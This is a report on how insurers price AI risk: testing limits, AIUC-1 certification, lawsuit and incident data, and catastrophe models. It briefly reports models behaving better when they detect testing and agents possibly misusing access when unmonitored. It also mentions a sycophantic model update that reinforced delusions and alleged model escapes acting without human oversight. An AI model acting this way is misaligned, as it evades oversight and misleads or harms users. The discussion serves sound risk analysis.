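If the underwriter sends the chatbot 300 typical requests and it handles all of them correctly, the test still cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A chatbot that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A 1% failure rate is 100 times the rate in the formula and would raise the premium from $360,000 to $36 million.

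The chatbot would have to complete about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000. It would probably fail at least once even if it were as reliable as the insurer assumed, because a chatbot that fails an average of once in 10,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

An insurer can send a chatbot 30,000 questions cheaply, but checking the answers is expensive. It could use another AI model as a grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, it would raise about 30 false alarms, compared with the three real failures the insurer expected. People could review the 33 or so flagged answers in an afternoon, but they would not see any failures the grader missed. A grader that uses a similar model may well make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

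Measuring an improvement takes even more trials. If the bank switched to a model that failed half as often, its premium under the formula would fall from $360,000 to $180,000. But the insurer would need about 470,000 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bank might pay more for a safer model if that lowered its premium, but an insurer can't offer a discount for a difference it can't measure. This weakens one of the main ways insurance could influence frontier developers. With a million real tasks a year, the bank would eventually have enough data of its own, provided it noticed the failures and the model didn't change in the meantime.

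Red teaming does not solve this problem. If testers break the chatbot in 3 of 1,000 attempts, the insurer still has to guess how many attacks the chatbot will face and how skilled the attackers will be, so the results resemble claims records less than Dattani's phrase "synthetic data" suggests. Trout and colleagues are more careful. They use red teaming mainly to estimate how bad a failure could be, and performance evaluations to estimate how often failures happen.

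Underwriters can partly solve the problem by pooling results. If 100 similar chatbots each pass 300 trials, the insurer has 30,000 clean trials and a decent estimate of their average failure rate. But it still can't tell which of the 100 are dangerous, and identifying them was supposed to be the main advantage of testing over claims records.

A better option is to limit what the system can do. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The relevant controls in AIUC's standard include a list of approved tools, transaction limits, a log of every tool the agent uses and, optionally, human approval. If software outside the model allows refunds of at most $500 each and 100 a day, the chatbot cannot refund more than $50,000 in a day, whatever the model outputs. An underwriter can verify that limit by inspecting the software,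 without estimating a failure rate. However, a refund limit does not cap the cost of bad advice.

Some advanced models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. This hardly matters for a chatbot that misquotes a fee because it has the wrong information, but it matters much more for an agent that might misuse its access when it detects no monitoring. Running more tests of the same kind won't help. Replaying real customer requests might, because they are harder for the model to distinguish from normal work.

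Finally, the system may change after the insurer has tested it. AIUC recommends reassessment after changes to the model version, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions or number of users, among other things. It suggests retesting only what the change affects. A bank could easily make several such changes in a year, and its model provider could make others. An insurer that tested the chatbot in January might by June be covering a version it had never tested, at the price it set in January. Trout and colleagues want model providers to tell insurers which version each customer is using and how often the provider's own safeguards block that customer's requests.

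### Insuring a measured error rate

Munich Re's performance guarantees partly avoid the problem of rare failures, because the insurer can choose a kind of failure that happens often enough to measure. Before insuring the fraud-detection seller's promise to catch 95% of fraudulent payments, for example, Munich Re could test the software on 10,000 past frauds. If it caught 9,600, its true detection rate on frauds of that kind would almost certainly be between 95.5% and 96.5%. A few thousand trials are enough to measure a failure rate of one in 25.

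The insurer can then estimate how often the software will fall short of the guarantee through bad luck alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small customer has 500 frauds a year and the software's true catch rate is 96%. The software would miss 20 frauds a year on average, but in about 11% of years it would miss more than 25 and fall below the guarantee. If the seller had promised to refund a $100,000 fee in that case, the expected cost would be about $11,000 a year. For a customer with 10,000 frauds a year, the expected cost would be close to zero.

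The main remaining danger is that conditions will change after the test. Fraudsters look for tricks that the software misses, and if they find one, the catch rate may fall for every customer at once. Munich Re must therefore still judge how quickly conditions will change, but it starts from a failure rate that it has good reason to believe.

This approach works only where a seller can define failure and count it. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, the insurer Mosaic now uses Munich Re's method to offer AI vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover against "defined AI performance failures". The policies are meant to complement cyber and errors and omissions insurance, which still cover data breaches, outages and negligent deployment. A guarantee on the average error rate gives the seller a reason to keep that rate low, but no reason to prevent a disaster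 so rare that it barely affects the average.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC has tried to combine the questionnaire, the tests and the follow-up in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Its main users so far are companies that sell agents. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first to be certified. It also bought what TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes as the first insurance policy for an AI agent.

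According to Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, a company gets the certificate in three steps. AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent for false statements, data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to hidden instructions. Finally, Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a company's policies and controls as part of the same scheme.

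The certificate lasts 12 months, but the company has to pass new technical tests every quarter to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents. Quarterly tests and revisions are a sensible response to how fast AI changes, and much better than an annual questionnaire. But AIUC has not published what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test, so it is unclear how long a failing agent could keep its certificate.

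The tests use a library of more than 5,000 scenarios based on real incidents. These are not a random sample of an agent's everyday work, and many are variations on the same few attacks. Even a perfect score on a random sample of that size would allow a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700, six times the rate in the bank's example. Mindgard points out that the number of scenarios matters less than whether they suit the particular agent's tools and permissions. The tests are good for finding weaknesses that the company can then fix, but much less useful for working out a premium.

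AIUC says safer systems will cost less to insure. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares certification to the airbags and anti-lock brakes that earn drivers a discount. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports his view that agents that pass "could get better terms". Dattani has also said that unmet requirements would affect a company's premium, but neither Dattani nor Kvist has said by how much.

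### Do certificates predict claims?

Nobody has published evidence that AIUC-1 certification, or a score on any other AI test, predicts insurance claims. Trout and colleagues effectively acknowledge that insurers don't yet know which controls reduce losses or which tests are most predictive. They expect insurers to learn this from the first years of intensive auditing.

Finding out whether certified companies make fewer claims will take a lot of policies. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies made a claim each year and only 1% of certified companies did. An insurer would need about 2,300 policies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large within a year. AIUC may also lack uncertified customers to compare, because Mindgard describes AIUC's insurance as something companies buy after they are certified. AIUC could instead check whether companies that did worse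 on its tests made more claims, though it would still need many customers.

Lower claims among certified companies would not prove that the certificate made them safer, because careful companies may be more likely to seek one. An insurer could still charge certified companies less if they make fewer claims, whatever the reason. But the reason matters if insurance is meant to reduce harm, because a discount for companies that were already careful does not make them safer.

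Trout and colleagues, encouraged by the example of fire insurance, imagine a similar score for AI agents. The Insurance Services Office scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire departments, water supply and emergency communications, and property insurers charge less where the scores are higher. The office also collects more than 1,200 pieces of data on how well each community adopts and enforces building codes. One study found that updated codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. But the fire schedule dates back to 1915, so insurers have had more than a century of fires to check it against, and AI agents, unlike buildings, get new versions every few months.

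### Who pays if the certificate is wrong

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit ratings agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. Those fees contributed to inflated ratings. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

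Companies that want a certificate also have a good deal of control over the assessment. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which of its products to submit and with which tools and data. The company also chooses its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. A bank that buys a certified agent might find that the certificate covers a different version that can do less.

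AIUC's founders reply that they have "skin in the game", because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. AIUC is a managing general agent, so its partner insurers pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of these insurers, and says that AIUC earns a commission on each premium and may earn more if claims are low.

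Suppose AIUC earned a 20% commission, or $72,000, on the bank's $360,000 premium. If the chatbot then caused a $50 million loss, the insurer, not AIUC, would have to pay the claim. AIUC might lose its bonus, its partner and much of its future business, which could ruin a startup, but it has much less to lose than an insurer that keeps the whole risk. A young company might also reasonably prefer fast growth now to low claims later.

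The comparison with ratings agencies is too harsh in one respect, because the insurer behind AIUC has its own money at stake and therefore a strong reason to check AIUC's work. Armilla, which both tests AI systems and insures them, has a similar arrangement. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes the company as a coverholder, which is much like a managing general agent for insurers at the Lloyd's market in London. According to AgentInsured, a website about AI insurance, the Lloyd's insurer sets the limits and excluded industries, can audit Armilla's decisions, and must pay claims even if Armilla goes out of business.

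The founders' reply holds only for certified agents that are also insured. AIUC sells certification and insurance separately, so a company can display the certificate without buying a policy. If its agent then causes a loss, no insurer pays and AIUC loses no commission.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument that frontier developers should be required to buy liability insurance instead of being allowed to choose their own safety auditors, so that insurers put their own capital behind their assessments. This argument is strongest when the firm that assesses the risk also pays for the losses. Under delegated underwriting, an agent assesses the risk and the insurer pays, so the insurer has to know enough about AI to judge the agent's work.

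AIUC also has close ties to the industry it assesses. Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In 2025 AIUC raised $15 million from a group of investors led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. The group included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) puts the company's funding at $40 million by September 2026. These backgrounds bring useful expertise, but Mann has a stake in a company that certifies agents which may run on Anthropic's models.

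*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the source of the pricing formula, has 37 authors. Four work for AIUC, including Kvist, Dattani and the corresponding author, Trout. Others come from insurers, the broker Aon, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the paper notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The paper recommends frequent tests against a purpose-built standard, which is close to what AIUC sells. The recommendation may still be right, but this overlap is a reason to want evidence from insurance claims before relying on it.

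### What is known about prices

Sellers of AI cover advertise their policy limits but not their premiums. Neither the price of ElevenLabs' policy nor any discount for an AIUC-1 certificate is public, for example. Insurers could publish typical rates or the discount for a particular safeguard, even though premiums vary by customer. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect the number of AI policies, their premiums and their loss ratios.

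Prices may become easier to compare as insurers sell to smaller businesses, which usually buy more standardised policies. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurer entered this market in November. Thorough testing would be hard to justify for a customer paying a few thousand dollars a year. Cyber insurers solved a similar problem with automated scans that assess a company's security from outside in minutes, but such a scan is unlikely to show what an AI agent has permission to do.

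Many underwriters may not yet see much reason to charge extra for AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters questioned thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues conclude that underwriters are probably too relaxed, but they give no sample sizes when comparing the two figures, and the surveys asked about different things. A company could manage its chatbots well without a mature plan for autonomous agents, especially if it uses no agents.

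Without published discounts, companies also find it harder to plan. If the bank knew that its safeguards would save $90,000 a year, it could compare that with their cost, but it can't do so with a promise that safer systems "could get better terms."

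## What claims and incident records show

Insurers normally check their prices against the claims they pay. AI insurers can barely do this yet, so they and outside researchers also use lawsuits and public databases of AI failures, but all three sources are incomplete in different ways.

### Where loss data come from

Insurers' claims files are the best source in principle, because they record what each loss cost and how many policies were in force at the time. But insurers keep them private, and may not recognise the AI losses in them. If an accountant relies on a chatbot's wrong tax advice and a client sues, the insurer may record a professional error without asking where the advice came from. The files also leave out uninsured losses and those too small to exceed a deductible. Liability claims can take years to arrive, so a 2026 policy may show few claims only because others have not been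 filed yet.

Lawsuits are public, but researchers disagree on what counts as an AI lawsuit. In a George Washington University database, Trout and colleagues found 173 cases about generative or frontier AI filed from 2023 to 2025. They also cite a figure of about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025 alone.

Databases can also count the same dispute twice. The university's database had four duplicates, including a defamation claim against OpenAI listed once under a state court and once under a federal one. Other overlaps are harder to remove. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026, but they shared lawyers and their complaints had long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight lawsuits largely repeat one set of allegations.

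Most lawsuits settle, and the parties to an individual settlement usually keep the amount secret. But a judge has to approve the terms of a class-action settlement, which is why Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is public. Averaging the known payments therefore gives too much weight to class actions.

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI failures, relies on press reports and volunteers. It grows when journalists pay more attention to AI, and may miss more failures as they become too ordinary to report. Some failures also go unnoticed. A chatbot may give plausible wrong answers for months without anyone noticing, and a victim of hacking may never learn that the attacker used AI.

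Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine their claims with public reports in a shared database, and governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. They also propose an anonymous reporting scheme, like the one NASA runs for aviation, for less serious incidents. Insurers have often refused to share data on new risks because they hoped to price those risks better than their competitors.

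### The incident-to-usage index

More people use AI every year, so a rising number of incidents does not show that AI is becoming less safe. Road safety researchers account for growing use by dividing deaths by miles driven. AIUC tried a similar adjustment for frontier AI in an appendix to Trout and colleagues' paper.

Its incident index averages four series, each measured as a multiple of its 2023 value where data exist:

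| Series | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported failures of generative or frontier AI | Depends on press attention |
| Lawsuits | Cases about generative or frontier AI, mostly American | Counts allegations, not proven harm |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Complaints, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material | Rises when OpenAI gets better at detecting misuse |
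| Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | Same problem, and no figures for bans in 2023 |

The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, ChatGPT's daily messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. It gives business spending double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

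From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times:

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196

Recorded incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% in two years.

AIUC tested whether this result depended on any one source. When it left out each series in turn, the ratio still fell, reaching between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level in 2025. When it left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so it relied entirely on the companies' own disclosures. Its incident index rose to almost 146 times its starting value, and AIUC attributes this rise to gaps in the 2023 data.

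These tests cannot detect a bias that affects several series at once. For example, if the share of incidents recorded had fallen from 50% to 10%, that alone would explain the whole decline. AIUC suspects that growing underreporting affects the incident database more than growing press attention does. The companies' disclosures are probably biased upward, because they include misuse that the companies stopped and count more cases as detection improves.

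AIUC could compare incidents and usage within only one company, OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times while ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The main index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection could explain some of the gap, but the comparison is a good reason not to use the 80% figure to set a premium.

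AIUC says three years of data is too little to establish a statistical trend, and that the index cannot measure the absolute level of risk. The index also counts a banned account and a death equally. If incidents per use fell by 80% while their average cost rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would not change. An insurer that charges by headcount rather than usage could still face nearly four times as many incidents.

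### From a refund to wrongful deaths

The best-known early loss was about C$812, which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay over its chatbot's false promise (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Wolf River Electric, which sued Google in 2025, says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

Families began suing AI companies over deaths in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI the next year. Fortune (2025) called a case filed in December 2025 the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. OpenAI also faces a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

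No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records (Moen, 2026). Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle Garcia's case and four others, Duffy reported for CNN. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Insurers therefore lack the settlement amounts, which are the most important figures for them.

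The cases against OpenAI are less advanced. A California judge coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, and the families were still pursuing them in a San Francisco court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) described all twelve as wrongful-death suits, but some plaintiffs are suing over psychological harm to themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). An insurer that counted all twelve as wrongful-death suits would overestimate how many deaths it might have to pay for.

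Insurers' losses from these lawsuits depend heavily on whether the plaintiffs can prove that a chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had been at risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In the Florida State case, it argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If these defences succeed, a liability insurer might owe no damages but still have to pay the legal defence costs.

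Trout and colleagues think wrongful-death cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and many of the victims were young. With ten such cases, an insurer might need to set aside $20 million or $500 million. Future payments could also understate the harm. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Anyone with an unsettled claim may therefore receive only part of what it is worth.

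Trout and colleagues see the progression from refunds to deaths as a sign that the worst AI losses are getting worse. They are probably right, since people now trust AI with more important decisions, but the sequence of cases is weaker evidence than it looks because growing use alone could produce it. If one conversation in 10 million contributed to a death, a chatbot that had held a million conversations would probably have contributed to none, and one that had held 100 million would have contributed to about ten, even though each conversation was equally safe. An insurer would have to pay for those deaths whether the cause was a more dangerous product or more use, but its response would depend on which it was.

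### Why driverless cars are easier to price

Insurers have better loss data on driverless cars because they know how far the cars travel, crashes are common enough to count, and human drivers provide a benchmark.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compares liability claims against Waymo with human-driver claims data from the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so expected from human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the expected 26 or so. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The researchers worked for Waymo and Swiss Re, but the human benchmark came from more than 500,000 real claims.

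Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This figure counts crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault, while the earlier Swiss Re study counted insurance claims against Waymo, so the difference between the two results does not mean that the cars have become less safe.

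Even this record provides little evidence about the rarest crashes. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo has only recently driven about that far.

An average over past miles can also miss a fault that many cars share. Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car, a software fault can affect a whole fleet until the company corrects it. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Later that month Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

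General-purpose models have no standard measure of exposure comparable to miles driven for vehicles. AIUC's usage index counts a request for a recipe and a request for medical advice as one message each, though the risks differ. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot planned their daughter's withdrawal from the medicine that was keeping her alive. Counting text instead of messages does not solve the problem, because a model that reasons at length may process far more text to answer the same question.

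Insurers also lack a human benchmark for general models. To know whether chatbots increase suicides, an insurer would need to know how many of the same users would have died by suicide without them. People in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. People also keep finding new uses for general models, whereas driving changes little from year to year.

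The method can still work for a narrow deployment. For example, a bank can count how many refunds its chatbot gets wrong per 10,000 and compare that with its human staff's error rate. The model's developer cannot easily do this for every conversation its customers have.

### What no catastrophe so far can tell an insurer

There is no public record of an AI system causing anything close to a pandemic or the collapse of a country's infrastructure. This is good news, but weak evidence about the risk. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of three years without one is (1 − p)³. At the usual 5% significance level, the highest value of p that three quiet years cannot rule out is:

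(1 − p)³ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

A fourth year without an event lowers the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly probability to about 53%. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1% at the same confidence level would take almost 300 event-free years in total. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is implausible for AI.

Insurers can learn much more easily from routine claims than from disasters that affect every customer at once. An insurer with 300 similar and independent customers gets 300 years of experience in one year. But if a single disaster would affect all of them, insuring more customers does not add years of experience.

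An estimate of 63% would still not be sensible. Suppose an insurer starts out thinking that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. Three years without a catastrophe have a 97% chance of happening if the risk is 1% and a 34% chance if it is 30%, so the insurer should now be about 74% confident in the lower figure. If it had been choosing between 1% and 0.1%, its confidence in the lower figure would have risen only from 50% to 50.7%, even though the price of covering a catastrophe would differ tenfold between the two.

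Insurers therefore need other evidence, such as near misses. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that frontier developers have investigated thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which their models acted without human intervention. If 1,000 escapes happened each year and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1%. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the risk would be nearly 10%. Good incident reports could establish the number of escapes. The chance that one becomes a catastrophe is harder to estimate, but investigators can examine how far each escape got and which safeguards stopped it. Tests before release can also help by measuring what a model could do if those safeguards failed.

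Experts can combine this evidence into a probability. In structured expert judgment, several specialists make separate estimates, and the organiser may give more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, who estimated that serious accidents would happen about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report from the same period put the figure at once every 20,000 years, but a later study found that the insurers were roughly right. Insurers can thus make useful estimates from very little data, though experts can also be wrong by a large factor, as the government's were. Because dozens of reactors ran at the same time, a few years of operation could begin to reveal a bad estimate, but an insurer that misjudges the risk of a global AI catastrophe may get no such warning.

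## What catastrophe models and scenarios show

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how much one event could cost them across many policies and how much money they need to survive it. They first used these models for hurricanes and earthquakes, and several firms now sell versions for cyberattacks. For AI, modellers have published detailed lists of what could go wrong, but almost no probabilities or loss estimates.

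### What correlation does to a premium

An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the annual total is about $3 million, and the insurer can charge about $14,300 per policy.

Now suppose one cause would trigger all 1,000 losses at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. To survive that payout, it needs about $1 billion of capital. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $80 million a year, eight times the expected loss. The insurer would have to charge about $90,000 per policy before expenses, and few customers would pay nine times what they expect to lose.

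Most real risks fall between these extremes, but even a weak correlation matters. If the correlation between any two policies is only 0.01, the standard deviation more than triples, to $10.4 million:

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999 × 0.01)) ≈ 10.4

A large reinsurer could charge much less than $90,000, because the same $1 billion can also back its hurricane and earthquake policies, and these disasters seldom coincide. The saving is smaller if one AI failure leads to claims under cyber, liability and directors' policies at the same time.

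### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts. The event set lists possible events, each with a yearly probability. Exposure data show which policyholders an event would reach. Damage estimates give the loss to each of those policyholders. The model then applies financial terms, such as deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance, to calculate what the insurer pays.

In cyber models, an event is usually an attack or a technical failure. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of the cyber modelling firm CyberCube, describes the framework behind the firm's event catalogue. Each event combines an attacker, a method, a shared technology and an impact. Moody's (2024) builds its simulated malware attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

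Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 policyholders rely on the same AI provider, and each loses $100,000 for every day it is offline. Their policies pay nothing for the first 12 hours of an outage, and at most $1 million in total. A model with three invented events might look like this:

| Event | Yearly probability | Loss per affected policyholder | Insurer pays each | Insurer pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
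| One-day outage | 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Three-day outage | 2% | $300,000 | $250,000 | $100 million |
| Poisoned update that damages customers' software | 0.5% | $3 million | $1 million | $400 million |

If, for simplicity, we count only the worst event in each year, the insurer has about a 12% chance of an event that costs at least $20 million, a 2.5% chance of one that costs at least $100 million, and a 0.5% chance of one that costs $400 million. On a graph, these points form an exceedance probability curve, which shows how likely the insurer is to lose more than any given amount. Insurers use the curve to decide how much reinsurance to buy and how far to expand, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Updates Cyber Application Offerings, Targets ‘Silent’ Cyber Risks* (2021).

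Each event adds $2 million to the expected yearly loss, but the poisoned update determines how much capital the insurer needs, and its probability has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has data that could distinguish a probability of 0.5% from 0.4%, yet if the modeller had chosen 0.4%, the event would be rarer than once in 200 years, and the insurer's one-in-200-year loss would fall from $400 million to $100 million.

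### Where AI losses could accumulate

The most obvious shared cause is a failure at a model provider, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the business market. The provider might go offline or release an update that makes its model worse. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it did things like reinforce delusions. A government might also intervene. According to Laux and colleagues, the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. It returned on July 1 with new safeguards. A business that depended on the model would have lost access to it without any technical failure.

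Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. But a backup only helps if the developer knows when to switch. Developers can easily spot an outage, but they might not notice for weeks that an update has made a model's answers slightly worse.

Insurers also don't know how much each customer depends on its provider. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. An outage is a nuisance for a company that uses Claude to draft emails, but it may stop the business of one that uses Claude to approve loans. Bitsight's *After Mythos* argues that a flaw in widely shared software causes a large loss only if companies' revenue depends on that software.

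Charging for accumulation risk could reward the wrong providers. Suppose the insurer can add one customer, who uses either the large provider or a small rival whose updates are twice as likely to be poisoned. The large provider's customer would add $1 million to the insurer's worst loss, and therefore $80,000 a year to its capital costs. The rival's customer would add almost nothing to its capital costs and only $5,000 more in expected losses. The insurer would reasonably prefer the rival's customer, which rewards the rival for being small even though its updates are riskier.

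Many AI products also reuse the same components. Trout and colleagues say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it. Laux and colleagues expect AI coding tools to spread the same code libraries even more widely. However, developers rebuild much of this technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses.

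AI agents could also cause widespread losses by interacting with each other. Suppose thousands of shoppers' agents learned from one another which wording persuades merchants' chatbots to give refunds. Every merchant could lose money in the same week, with no provider or component at fault. Trout and colleagues compare such feedback loops to bank runs and to trading algorithms that cause sudden market crashes. The failures seen so far have been brief and have not caused catastrophic losses. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. Modellers can at least try to count a provider's customers, but they have no comparable list of which agents will influence which.

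A single court ruling could make thousands of policies riskier at once. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Moody's sells a model for this kind of risk, called CoMeta. It says in *Casualty and financial lines insurance solutions* that the model monitors more than 300 emerging liability risks, links them to named companies and estimates how often losses might occur and how large they might be.

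The insured loss would also depend on whom the courts hold responsible. Matthew Harrison of Moody's, quoted in Insurance Business' *AI liability uncertainty and data centre risks test insurers*, calls this the key uncertainty. Suppose AI systems create $10 billion of legal liability. If it all falls on three developers with $500 million of insurance each, insurers pay at most $1.5 billion, but if it falls evenly on 10,000 deployers with $1 million of insurance each, they pay the full $10 billion.

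### AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI can also cause a very bad year for insurers by making ordinary attacks more common. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan told a meeting of actuaries in 2025 that if an attacker can carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10, "that could start to look like an aggregation", even though language models do not hit a thousand organisations at once (Actuarial Review, *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*).

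For example, if a new tool tripled the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 3%, the insurer with 1,000 independent policies would expect to pay $30 million but would have collected only $14.3 million in premiums. Reinsurance that covers one large event might not help, because the insurer would have about 30 separate small losses.

Such attacks have already begun. Laux and colleagues describe an unsophisticated attacker who used AI in early 2026 to find and break into more than 600 security devices with weak passwords, in at least 55 countries. In July an AI agent carried out an entire ransomware attack, from navigating the network to demanding a ransom. According to Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, Moody's thinks malware that can adapt and act without human direction is still three to five years away, but that estimate already looks too long.

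Break-ins through weak passwords give insurers a reason to reward good security. Attacks on infrastructure pose a greater accumulation risk, because a power failure can close thousands of businesses however good their own security is.

Some cyber models already allow for a sudden rise in attacks. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives a 25% chance that cyber insurers' loss ratios will exceed their plans by at least 10 percentage points in a year, a 10% chance of at least 20 points, and a "low single-digits" chance of at least 30 points. An insurer that collected $100 million in premiums would have a 10% chance of paying at least $20 million more than planned.

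The worst of these outcomes has a precedent in 2019, when ransomware helped to raise US cyber loss ratios by an average of 30 points. That is consistent with CyberCube's estimate, since a 3% yearly chance implies a 26% chance of at least one such rise in a decade. But the estimates reflect the model's existing assumptions and don't measure what has changed because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. CyberCube calls Mythos a good reason to review those assumptions. Its catastrophe model also has a "High" setting for periods when attacks are easier, but the insurer has to decide when to use it.

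The overall effect of AI could still be small if defenders benefit as much as attackers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) considers the balance between the two unknown.

### What the published scenarios estimate

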